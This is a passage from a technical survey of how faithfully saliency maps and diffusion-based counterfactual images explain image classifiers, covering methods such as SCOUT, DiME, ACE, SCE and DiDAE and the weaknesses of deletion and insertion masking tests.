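Here $h_c$ and $h_{c'}$ are the probabilities of the two classes, and $a$ is a map made by multiplying each cell's activations by their gradients, as in HiResCAM. The first factor is high where a cell supports class $c$, and the second is high where it gives little support to $c'$. The third is the map for a confidence score $s$, such as the highest class probability, and helps separate similar classes whose maps both cover the whole bird. SCOUT repeats the calculation on a photograph of class $c'$ with the classes reversed, and highlights the strongest region in each picture.

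SCOUT processed 26.51 images per second on VGG-16, compared with 0.02 for Goyal and colleagues' exhaustive search, and 78.54 compared with 1.13 on ResNet-50. The VGG-16 comparison used a 14 × 14 grid, which gives the exhaustive search 16 times as many pairs to test as a 7 × 7 grid. SCOUT was also more precise at marking body parts that differ between two species. On VGG-16, when the two species were chosen at random, its precision was 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the exhaustive search. When the species were similar, the scores were 0.64 and 0.56.

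Those precision figures measure plausibility, because they come from human annotations of the birds. SCOUT never edits the images, so it doesn't show that swapping the two regions would change the decision. It also has the weaknesses of gradients. In the toy example, the first factor is zero for both wings, so the whole product is zero. The version with the best results takes its confidence score from a separate network, so part of that map doesn't come from the classifier.

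### Explaining misclassified birds and dogs

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* combines region swaps with saliency maps to explain mistakes. Its method, FG-VCE, takes replacement cells from 20 reference images that the network classifies correctly. To decide which cell to replace, it dims the feature grid h around one cell at a time and measures the fall in the prediction p:

$$s_k = p(h) - p\big(h\odot(1-G_k)\big)$$

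$G_k$ is a bell-shaped bump centred on cell k. With the paper's settings, the chosen cell disappears completely and its direct neighbours lose 46% of their strength. The paper calls this "saliency partition" and presents $s_k$ as an approximate Shapley value. But the method tests only one combination of hidden cells for each value, so it is closer to occlusion. Two wings far apart on the grid would again receive no saliency.

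FG-VCE replaces the cell with the highest value. For the replacement, it considers only the most influential cells of each reference image and picks one that is similar to the old cell and raises the probability of the correct class. It then recalculates the values and repeats, up to 100 times. It produces two maps, one showing what supported the wrong class and one showing what supports the correct class after the swaps. When the network mistook a cactus wren for a roadrunner (*Geococcyx*), the first map marked the head and the second marked the area around the feet.

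The paper evaluates the maps with a deletion test and an insertion test. The insertion test adds the highest-rated pixels to a blurred image, and higher scores are better. On birds with ResNet-50, FG-VCE had the best insertion score, 43.02, followed by a class activation method called FG-CAM with 41.31. With VGG, FG-CAM scored higher than FG-VCE, 39.26 against 34.25. On dogs with ResNet-50, SCOUT had a better (lower) deletion score than FG-VCE, 11.24 against 12.08. FG-VCE took 5.2 seconds per explanation, compared with 6.7 for Goyal and colleagues' method.

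It is unclear how much the partition step contributes. Leaving it out lowered the ResNet-50 insertion score on birds to 41.71. The deletion score without it was 10.14, but the full method's score is 10.27 in one of the paper's tables and 9.27 in another. The step therefore made deletion either slightly worse or somewhat better.

### Several minimal sets

A photograph can have more than one minimal set of regions. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets to keep rather than remove. Each set had to preserve at least 90% of the class probability when black or blur covered the rest of the photograph. For 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough. In their widest search, about 18% of photographs had at least two such sets with no patch in common, and about 31% had between two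 and five sets if the sets could share one patch. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a similar result, with more than one set for about 30% of 5,000 images.

The sets of patches that are sufficient for a class determine which removals change the classifier's answer, provided that adding patches to a sufficient set never changes the answer. A removal must then take at least one patch from every sufficient set, as with the toy's two wings. If a photograph had exactly two sufficient sets of five patches each, with none in common, removing one patch from each would change the answer, and there would be 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. SEDC would report one pair, and the other eight patches would look irrelevant although they matter just as much.

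Real classifiers don't always meet that condition. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a small set of pixels was enough for the classifier to answer "ladybug", but adding 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the answer to "adolescent newt".

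## Counterfactual images made by generative models

Generative models, which learn from a large collection of pictures how to produce new ones, can make changes to the original image that region swaps can't, such as widening a smile slightly or darkening someone's hair. Region swaps can only reuse what is already in some photograph. The generated result is a complete picture that anyone can run through the classifier, but a realistic picture can hide what the classifier responded to.

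### The nearest realistic image

Bender and colleagues write the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{\tilde x}\ d(x,\tilde x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(\tilde x)<0\ \text{ and }\ \tilde x\in\mathcal M$$

Here x is the original image, x̃ is the counterfactual and d measures the distance between them. The score f is positive for the original class and negative for the other, and $\mathcal M$ is the set of realistic images.

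The last condition matters even in the toy bird classifier. Suppose each patch can have any brightness from 0 to 1. The smallest total change that stops the full picture from being classified as a "bird" is to dim both wings to one sixth and leave the beak alone, which lowers the score from 4 to 2. But if patches in real pictures are always either fully visible or fully black, the dimmed image is off-distribution, and the nearest realistic counterfactual is a bird with a beak and no wings.

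Because the wing term is saturated, a search that follows the gradient darkens only the beak and stalls at a score of 3, without finding either answer.

With real networks, the more common problem is that the search succeeds too easily. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, illustrate this with a simple attack called the Fast Gradient Sign Method. If L measures how far the prediction is from the target class y′, one step of the attack is

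$$x' = x-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y')\big)$$

Suppose every pixel value moves by the same small amount η, in whichever direction lowers L. L then falls by approximately η times the sum of the absolute gradients. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the effects of these small changes can add up to a change of class while the picture looks the same to a person. The result is an adversarial example, and only the requirement of realism can rule it out.

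Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers tend to produce meaningful changes to an image, but these changes explain a different, often less accurate classifier. A generative model can restrict the search for counterfactuals to realistic images without altering the classifier.

### DiME

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Training mixes random noise ε into a clean image $x_0$:

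$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

As the noise level $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, until only noise is left. The network learns to reverse this process in small steps. It produces a new picture if it starts from pure noise, but if it starts from a lightly noised photograph, it keeps the overall structure and regenerates the fine detail in the style of its training images.

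Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiME, which steers this repainting towards the target class:

1. Add noise to the photograph up to level 60 of 200.
2. Denoise the current noisy image completely and give the clean result to the classifier, which never saw noisy images in training.
3. Compute a loss that combines the classifier's error on the target class with a penalty for differing from the original, and take its gradient.
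4. Take one denoising step from the noisy image, shifted in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.
6. If the class hasn't changed, start again with more weight on the classification error. After three weights, the attempt counts as a failure.

If $z_t$ is the noisy image and the diffusion model predicts an average μ and a variance Σ for the next one, the shifted step draws

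$$z_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(z_t)-\Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla L,\ \Sigma(z_t)\big)$$

Backpropagating through every denoising step would take too much memory, so DiME approximates the gradient by taking it at the clean image and dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. DiME is still slow because each of the 60 noise levels needs its own denoising run. Oueslati and colleagues report a total of around 1,800 steps per counterfactual.

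### ACE

ACE (Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations) starts from an ordinary adversarial attack and puts a diffusion model between the image and the classifier. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, define a filter $F_\tau$ that adds a little noise to an image and removes it again. The attack then looks for an image x′ that minimises

$$L_{\text{class}}\big(F_\tau(x');\,y'\big)+\lambda_d\, d(x',x)$$

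The filter removes most of the faint noise that an ordinary attack produces, so the attack has to make changes that the filter doesn't remove. The gradient passes back through the whole filter, which is feasible because the filter uses only 5 denoising steps on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces.

After 50 rounds of optimisation, ACE compares the result with the original and makes a mask of the areas that changed most. It then denoises the image again with RePaint, which at every step keeps the new content inside the mask and restores the original content outside it. This is meant to undo side effects of the first denoising, such as a changed hairstyle when the target is a smile.

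DiME and ACE nearly always change the classifier's decision on small CelebA faces. *FiRe* lists flip rates of 97.2% for DiME and 97.6% for the better version of ACE on the "smiling" task. But flip rates depend heavily on settings. On larger faces, DiME changed only 41% of decisions with its default settings, and Jeanneret and colleagues raised this to 97% by giving the classifier's loss more weight.

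They also found a bias in FID, the usual measure of realism, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A counterfactual shares most of its pixels with the original photograph, so a method can get a good FID by changing very little. ACE scored 1.27 and DiME 3.17, where lower is better, but the scores rose to 3.97 and 4.89 when the counterfactuals were compared with different photographs.

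### What a realistic picture can hide

If the classifier's decision changes, at least one of the alterations mattered, but not necessarily all of them did. A generator learns which features tend to occur together, so it may add makeup along with a smile even if the classifier ignores makeup. ACE's mask restores areas that changed little, but it doesn't test whether each remaining change was necessary.

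The generator can also hide a flaw in the classifier. If a classifier relies on a faint texture that means nothing to people, a faithful counterfactual would change that texture, but a method designed to avoid such changes will show a more sensible one. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) uses a second, adversarially trained classifier to correct the gradient of the one it explains. According to *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), when the two gradients point in very different directions, the counterfactual mainly follows the second classifier. It may therefore look convincing without showing what the first classifier responds to.

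Bender and colleagues argue that a poor-quality image that reveals the features the classifier used is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't. They also point out that realistic images can still be adversarial examples. A classifier's score can have small dips even among realistic images, so a slight change in skin tone might change the prediction from "smiling" to "not smiling". Searching for the nearest image that changes the prediction makes this more likely, because such a dip may be closer to the original than any image with a different mouth. DiME and ACE have no specific protection against this.

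Standard quality scores can be better for meaningless edits than for meaningful ones. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* compares ways of editing 100 photographs to turn sorrel horses into zebras and the reverse. Editing the pixels directly inside a mask changed the classifier's decision 95% of the time and had the best FID, 26.8 (lower is better). Editing a compressed representation of the image with the paper's own mask had an FID of 48.6 but produced visibly more meaningful changes. COUT, which measures how strongly the classifier's output moves from the old class to the new one, was only 0.07 for the pixel edits, compared with 0.81 for the other methods.

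### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

Bender and colleagues take three requirements from a 1993 paper on expert systems. Fidelity, their word for faithfulness, requires a plausible change that the classifier responds to strongly. Understandability requires that only a few meaningful features change. Sufficiency requires giving the user several different counterfactuals if the classifier relies on several features.

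Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), has a mechanism for each:

1. Train a copy of the classifier that imitates its answers but has a smoother score.
2. Use the copy's gradient, filtered through a diffusion model as in ACE, to move the image towards the other class.
3. Apply RePaint after every step, rather than only at the end.
4. Stop when the original classifier changes its decision.
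5. Lock the features that have changed and search again, so that the next counterfactual has to change something else.

Smoothing would also help with the toy bird. The gradient at the wings is zero in the full picture, but its average over a wide enough range of pictures is not, because some of those pictures have two dim wings. In the artificial dataset Square, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness usually matches it. On this dataset, SCE changed every decision with smoothing but only 2% without it.

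Four formulas measure the results. The flip rate is the share of attempts that change the decision. The non-adversarial rate is the share of those flips that also change the decision of a second classifier, which the researchers distil from the original, meaning that they train it to imitate the original's outputs, starting from different random weights:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{N_{\text{flipped}}}{N_{\text{total}}},\qquad \text{non-adversarial rate}=\frac{N_{\text{flipped by both}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}$$

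The other two use Δ, the difference between the original and the counterfactual on a list of meaningful features. For faces, a separate network scores 40 attributes, such as smiling and blond hair.

$$\text{sparsity}=1-\frac{\mathrm{avg}\,|\Delta|}{\max|\Delta|},\qquad \text{diversity}=1-\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)$$

Sparsity is 1 minus the average change in the other attributes divided by the largest change. If an edit changes "smiling" by 4 and the other 39 attributes by 1 each, its sparsity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Diversity compares two counterfactuals for the same image, and is 0 if they change the same attributes in the same proportions and 1 if they change entirely different ones.

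The hardest test for faces uses CelebA with a mark like a copyright tag in the bottom right corner. The tag tends to appear with one of the two classes, "smiling" and "not smiling", so the classifier can use it as a shortcut. The table gives results for a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with and without the tag. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME that estimates the clean image in one step. The fifth column is the flip rate multiplied by the non-adversarial rate, which gives the share of all attempts that changed both classifiers' decisions. All numbers are percentages.

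| Dataset | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Both classifiers flipped | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With tag | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 19.0 | 29.3 | 1.8 |
| With tag | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| With tag | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With tag | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 72.5 | 30.9 |
| Without tag | ACE | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 78.9 | 19.2 |
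| Without tag | DiME | 100.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 73.0 | 42.4 |
| Without tag | FastDiME | 100.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 38.8 |
| Without tag | SCE | 81.0 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 72.9 |

With the tag, DiME changed the classifier's decision on most faces, but the copy agreed with only about one in eight of those changes. A high flip rate alone is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

SCE's lead on the tagged faces was much less consistent in other tests. On faces without the tag, ACE had a higher flip rate, non-adversarial rate and sparsity than SCE, and SCE changed both classifiers' decisions least often of the four methods. When a vision transformer replaced the ResNet on the tagged faces, SCE's non-adversarial rate fell to 63.9%, though ACE's was lower at 54.6%. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, SCE changed 53.0% of decisions, compared with 93.0% for DiME.

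Bender and colleagues designed both SCE and the non-adversarial rate used to test it. SCE searches for images that change the decision of a distilled copy of the classifier, and the non-adversarial rate measures how many images change the decision of another distilled copy. This similarity probably gives SCE an advantage, much as Score-CAM does well on tests that mask the image.

### Agreement with a copy

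The copy starts from different random weights, so an edit that exploits a quirk of the original's weights will often fail on it. If the edit also flips the copy's prediction, that is some evidence that the original flip wasn't an accident, but it doesn't establish that the edit shows what the original classifier relies on.

Some meaningless edits change the predictions of many networks. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, give the example of a universal adversarial pattern, which can fool every classifier trained on the same data. Such a pattern would get a perfect non-adversarial rate. If it also fooled the network that scores the attributes, it could do well on sparsity and diversity too.

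They think this partly explains SCE's own results. In their hair colour tests, SCE had a non-adversarial rate of 96.5%, but a random sample of its counterfactuals often showed faces covered with masks and textures that don't look like real faces.

Disagreement between the original network and its distilled copy is also ambiguous. Distillation trains the copy to match the original on a limited set of images, so the two may differ on a counterfactual because the copy is imperfect. And if the original does have a dip in its score at that point, an edit that exploits the dip is a correct, if unhelpful, account of what the original does. The non-adversarial rate is better understood as measuring whether an edit reflects behaviour that similar networks share. That is useful for finding shortcuts, which similar networks tend to learn from the same data, but it does not measure how faithful an edit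 is to one network.

### Repairing a classifier

A more practical test is whether counterfactuals help to fix the classifier. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation. It generates a counterfactual for each training image and asks a teacher whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, the procedure adds the counterfactual to the training data with the original image's label and retrains the classifier.

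A classifier that has seen very few blond men may treat male features as evidence against "blond". A counterfactual for a blond woman may then show a blond man, whom the classifier labels "not blond". The teacher sees that the hair is still blond and corrects the label. Training on the corrected example teaches the classifier to ignore the person's sex.

The teacher can be a person who knows the subject, even if they don't know about the shortcut in advance. For large experiments, the researchers often use an "oracle", a second classifier trained on data without the shortcut. They decide when to stop by tracking the share of new counterfactuals that the teacher accepts, because validation images may contain the same shortcut as the training images, which makes validation accuracy a poor guide.

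The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that the repair removes, measured on images where the shortcut no longer predicts the class:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{1-\text{accuracy before}}$$

On the faces with the copyright tag, the gain was 69.6% with SCE, 37.8% with ACE, 8.3% with FastDiME and 3.0% with DiME. These gains are better evidence for SCE than its non-adversarial rate, because the final measurement uses independent test images and training on a meaningless pattern is unlikely to change how the classifier responds to tags.

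Gain measures usefulness rather than faithfulness, since a few good counterfactuals may be enough for a repair even if most are misleading. Gain also varies a lot between experiments. DiME's gain on Square was 9.3% in the 2025 paper that introduced SCE and 69.1% in the 2026 tests, which used four runs and a somewhat different protocol.

### Editing one feature at a time with DiDAE

The 2026 paper replaces the gradient search with a single calculation. Its method, DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders), uses a large pretrained network such as CLIP to turn an image into a list of numbers z. A dictionary supplies directions in that space, ideally one for each meaningful feature, such as hair colour. To change feature k, DiDAE moves its value from $c_k$ to $c'_k$ along the direction $v_k$:

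$$z' = z+(c'_k-c_k)\,v_k$$

The new value $c'_k$ is the lowest or highest that the feature takes in a set of validation images, so the edit is large enough to see but stays within a range that occurs in real data. DiDAE fits a linear model to the classifier's scores and picks whichever of the two values should push the decision towards the other class. A diffusion model then turns z′ back into an image, using noise stored from the original to preserve details such as pose and layout.

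The method needs no gradients and can reuse most of its computation for every feature of an image. The table gives the speed on one A100 graphics card and the gain after repair. The SCE results for hair colour and tissue come from a single run.

| Dataset | DiDAE images per second | SCE images per second | DiDAE gain | SCE gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 47.8 | 0.02 | 77.0% | 90.6% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 14.3 | 0.02 | 35.5% | 23.4% |
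| Camelyon17, tumours | 0.35 | 0.02 | 35.0% | 22.2% |

On tissue images, the gain varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 10 points), so DiDAE's lead is uncertain. DiDAE changed the decisions of both the classifier and its copy for 58.3% of the tissue images, compared with 43.0% for SCE. For hair colour, SCE had a much higher rate, 96.5% compared with 58.9% for DiDAE. The hair-colour classifier relied on both hair colour and sex, so when DiDAE changed one, the other often still supported the original class.

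Bender and colleagues also used DiDAE to search for unknown shortcuts. They trained a simple classifier on features from DINOv3, another large pretrained network, to tell freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. They then ranked the 6,144 directions in a public dictionary by how often an edit changed the real classifier's decision, counting only edits that changed the intended feature. The top direction changed the body of the railway car, which is a legitimate clue. The next two changed rail tracks and graffiti. Other researchers had already reported the graffiti shortcut, but the track shortcut was new, and the classifier labeled a view down an empty track as a freight car.

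One round of repair on the tracks direction raised accuracy, averaged over the groups with and without tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%. This cut the error rate by 21.6%, but the figure is based on few mistakes. Before the repair, the classifier was wrong about only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. The edits were also far from minimal, since many rearranged the whole scene instead of adding rails.

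In a second experiment, the researchers introduced a known bias by filtering the training photographs so that a jet of water almost always meant "fireboat" rather than "lifeboat". DiDAE ranked the water jet first. Running the real classifier on the edited pictures was essential because the linear model predicted far too many changed decisions. For a direction labelled "hertfordshire", it predicted 309 changes, but the real classifier changed only 4 of those decisions. For the water jet, the real classifier changed 92 of the predicted 444.

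DiDAE can only find features that its dictionary contains and its generator can render. If a classifier relies on something else, DiDAE may attribute the decision to the nearest feature available, or find nothing.

### Keeping the edit local

Other recent methods still follow the classifier's gradient but limit where the image can change. FiRe holds the image at one noise level and updates it up to 15 times, using a generator that predicts the clean image in a single step. Before each update, it computes a SmoothGrad map and selects the most important pixels (the top 5% when editing smiles). It blends the new content into those pixels, keeps the original pixels elsewhere, and stops when the target class reaches a probability of 85%.

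On the CelebA smile task, FiRe produced 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as *MaskDiME* (2026), which also uses the classifier's gradients to decide where to edit. Both had a flip rate of 100%, so flip rate can no longer distinguish the best methods. Stopping early helped keep the edits small. On larger faces, it lowered the average number of unintended attribute changes from 1.42 to 1.22.

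Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, deal with conflicts between the classifier and the generator. At each step, the generator moves the image in a direction v that makes it more realistic, while the classifier pushes it in a direction u towards the target class. CLEAR splits u into a part parallel to v and a part perpendicular to it:

$$u_\parallel=\frac{\langle u,v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v,\qquad u_\perp=u-u_\parallel$$

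If the parallel part opposes the generator, CLEAR weakens it, and removes it entirely when the angle between u and v is 120° or more. This makes the pictures more natural, and CLEAR had the best FID of the methods compared on larger faces (2.18 for smiles, against 2.51 for MaskDiME). But the same step could make an explanation less faithful. If a classifier relies on something that is unlikely under the generator, CLEAR may remove the part of the signal that would reveal it.

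Limiting the area that can be edited has a similar drawback. CLEAR uses Grad-CAM to find the area to edit and keeps only the largest connected patch, leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. This prevents accidental changes to the background, but it also rules out some correct explanations. If a classifier stops labelling an image "bird" only when both wings are removed, the explanation would need two separate patches. It might also need two if the classifier relies on both a face and a copyright tag in the corner.

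## Deletion, insertion and other masking tests of faithfulness

Masking tests are the standard way to compare saliency maps for faithfulness. A visual counterfactual includes an edited image that anyone can run through the classifier, but a saliency map doesn't, so researchers create edited images by removing or adding the regions the map marks. They then measure how the target class score changes. The results depend heavily on what fills the masked regions, and a map can do well on these tests without being faithful.

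### Deletion and insertion scores

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Sort the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Replace the most important ones with a fill, such as black, and record the class score.
3. Continue down the list until the fill covers the whole image.
4. Plot the score against the share of pixels replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a low area under the score curve is good because it means the score fell quickly. The insertion test starts from the fill alone and adds the most important pixels first, so a high area is good. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, not their values in the map.

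Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two scores as

$$\text{deletion}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\big(I\odot(1-M_k)+I_0\odot M_k\big),\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\big(I\odot M_k+I_0\odot(1-M_k)\big)$$

where $I$ is the image, $I_0$ the fill, $f_c$ the probability of the target class, and $M_k$ a mask that is 1 for the k most important of the N pixels.

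In the toy bird classifier, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline ranks the wings above the beak, while the gradient ranks the beak highest. If the wings are blackened one at a time and then the beak, the scores are 4, 4, 1 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 4 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 7. In the gradient's order, the scores are 4, 3, 3 and 0 and the area is 8, so Integrated Gradients does better on this test because its area is smaller.

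If the fill is instead grey, with a brightness of 0.5, two grey wings still add up to 1, so the wing term stays at its maximum. The scores for the Integrated Gradients order are 4, 4, 4 and 3.5, with an area of 11.75. The scores for the gradient's order are 4, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.5, with an area of 10.75, so the gradient does better, even though the classifier and the maps are the same as before.

| Order of patches | Deletion, black (lower is better) | Insertion, black (higher is better) | Deletion, grey | Insertion, grey |
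|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, wing, beak (Integrated Gradients) | 7 | 8 | 11.75 | 10.75 |
| Beak, wing, wing (gradient) | 8 | 7 | 10.75 | 11.75 |
| Wing, beak, wing | 9 | 9 | 11.25 | 11.25 |

With a black fill, the order wing, beak, wing is the best for insertion and the worst for deletion, so no single order can be best on both tests. The preservation and deletion searches gave different results on this classifier for the same reason.

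Real networks show the same conflict. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, compared eleven established methods on a ResNet-50 and 3,000 ImageNet photographs. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score (0.065) and the worst insertion score (0.154). Grad-CAM scored 0.139 on deletion and 0.563 on insertion. Integrated Gradients probably scores this way because it ranks scattered pixels highly. Blackening those pixels quickly ruins a photograph's texture, but showing only those pixels reveals little of the image.

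Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the method, network and dataset are the same. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the RISE paper reports a deletion score of 0.123, Zhang and McMillan report 0.139, and *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.175. These differences are about as large as the improvements that papers report.

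### Average drop, increase in confidence and win rate

Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced three simpler measures in the Grad-CAM++ paper. They multiply the photograph by its saliency map, which dims everything the map rates as unimportant, and run the classifier once on the result. If $Y_i$ is the class probability for the full image i and $O_i$ the probability for the dimmed one, then over N images

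$$\text{average drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i},\qquad \text{increase in confidence}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbf 1[O_i>Y_i]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a 50% drop. The win rate is the percentage of images on which one method's map causes a smaller drop than another method's.

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ had an average drop of 36.84%, compared with 46.56% for Grad-CAM. It increased confidence on 17.05% of images, compared with 13.42% for Grad-CAM, and had a win rate of 70.72%. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM++ again had the smaller average drop, but Grad-CAM increased confidence more often (21.43% of images, compared with 18.96%).

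Some papers reverse the procedure. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) darkens the highlighted parts instead of the rest, so a higher average drop is better.

A map can do well on average drop just by marking more of the image. In the toy example, the gradient's map keeps only the beak, and the score falls from 4 to 1, a drop of 75%. The Integrated Gradients map, scaled to a maximum of 1, keeps both wings and dims the beak to two thirds, for a drop of 8%. A map that marks everything has a drop of 0%.

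Poppi and colleagues built a map called Fake-CAM that is 1 everywhere except for the top left cell, which is 0, and does not depend on the class scores. On VGG-16 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, it had an average drop of 0.15% and an increase in confidence of 45.51%. Score-CAM, the best real method, did worse on both, with 26.13% and 24.75%.

Fake-CAM gives nearly all pixels the same value, so their order in the deletion and insertion tests is arbitrary. Deletion, where lower scores are better, correctly ranks Fake-CAM (0.329) below Grad-CAM (0.111). Insertion, where higher scores are better, doesn't always do so: on VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 0.357, well above Grad-CAM's 0.196.

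Poppi and colleagues propose combining average drop with the total brightness of the map, which should be low, and with how closely the map matches a second map made from the dimmed image. Fake-CAM scores almost zero on the combination because it is so bright. But the brightness term also penalises a faithful map of a classifier that uses the whole picture, such as one that recognises a "retro" photograph by its sepia tone.

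### Why the fill changes the ranking

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the fill matters. They explained the decisions of a ResNet-50 with more than 15 methods and calculated deletion scores on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used 11 fills: black, a random colour, three kinds of average colour, two kinds of noise, two ways of shuffling pixels, and two ways of scrambling the image's spatial frequencies. The methods' ranking on deletion varied greatly with the fill, but varied much less on insertion, which they tested on 14,000 explanations.

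The instability exists even for a linear classifier, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$. Replacing pixel i with a fill value $r_i$ lowers the score by

$$w_i\,(x_i-r_i)$$

For a linear model, replacing pixel $i$ with a fill value $r_i$ lowers the class score by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, and the best deletion score comes from replacing the pixels with the largest drops first. With a black fill, $r_i=0$ and the best order follows $w_i x_i$. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients from black, occlusion and RISE all give this order for a linear model. With any other fixed fill, the drop equals the Integrated Gradients credit with that fill as the reference image. A deletion test therefore partly measures whether the explanation method's reference image matches the test's fill.

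Picard and colleagues also consider adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. The expected change in the score is then $w_i/2$, which depends only on the weight, so the gradient and SmoothGrad contain all the relevant information. The paper's proposition is that disturbing the pixels with the largest weights first gives the lowest deletion score, but the sign is reversed. The noise brightens each pixel by 0.5 on average, so disturbing a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, and the order they call optimal is the worst one. Their broader argument still holds, because the best order with noise differs from the best order when pixels are replaced with black.

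The same algebra applies to insertion, so its steadier rankings need another explanation. Picard and colleagues estimated how unusual each edited image was from its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were clearly off-distribution, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. Insertion starts with only fill, and the methods that make the image familiar to the network in the fewest steps score well whatever the fill is. A steady ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles unfamiliar images more than which pixels it used to classify the original photograph.

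Insertion rankings also varied with the fill on a vision transformer, in a test of nine fills and 6,000 explanations. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, a remedy other researchers had proposed, did not remove this dependence either.

Picard and colleagues want a fill that removes information without making the image strange, but none of the 11 fills did both. Most weren't even neutral inputs for the ResNet-50, which often assigned images made entirely of fill to a class with high confidence.

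They also reject realistic inpainting, because it can restore the evidence that a mask removes, or even add more. For example, if a classifier recognises a husky by the snow around it and the saliency map marks the dog, the inpainting model may paint snow over the dog.

Their alternative is to compute a fill for each network. They search for an image that makes every value entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible:

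$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_\varphi\big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network without its last layer, and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns spatial frequencies into an image. The search keeps the strengths r of the frequencies at their average for natural images and changes only their phases φ, which determine where the patterns fall. The resulting images removed more information than other fills with the same degree of strangeness.

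This is a better compromise, but it isn't evidence that the new fill ranks explanations correctly, because there was no correct ranking to compare with. The fill is also designed to be empty when it covers the whole image, but a patch of it in the middle of a photograph creates new edges, and the network may respond to those.

### A random map as a control

A basic check on any test is whether it ranks a meaningless map last. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) included a map of random numbers among 16 maps and tested them on 15 combinations of dataset and convolutional network. The random map's average deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310. It came last in only 2 of the 15 combinations for deletion, but for insertion it came last in 11 with a black starting image and in 12 with a blurred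 one.

Nieradzik and colleagues propose testing saliency maps with tiny edits instead of large ones. They use the Fast Gradient Sign Method to change every pixel value by 1 out of 255, then undo the changes in the order given by the map. If the map is faithful, the class probability should recover quickly. The probability rose or held steady in 96.7% of steps, compared with 67.1% when pixels were inserted into a black image. The random map came last in all 15 combinations. SmoothGrad ranked first and the plain gradient second.

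That ranking was almost inevitable, because when changes are this small, undoing the change at one pixel restores the score in proportion to the size of the gradient there. A gradient map therefore gives almost the ideal order. Nieradzik and colleagues have solved the problem of strange images by testing something narrower. They test only whether a map identifies the pixels where a tiny change affects the score, so both wings of the toy bird would again count as unimportant.

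### Retraining the classifier: ROAR

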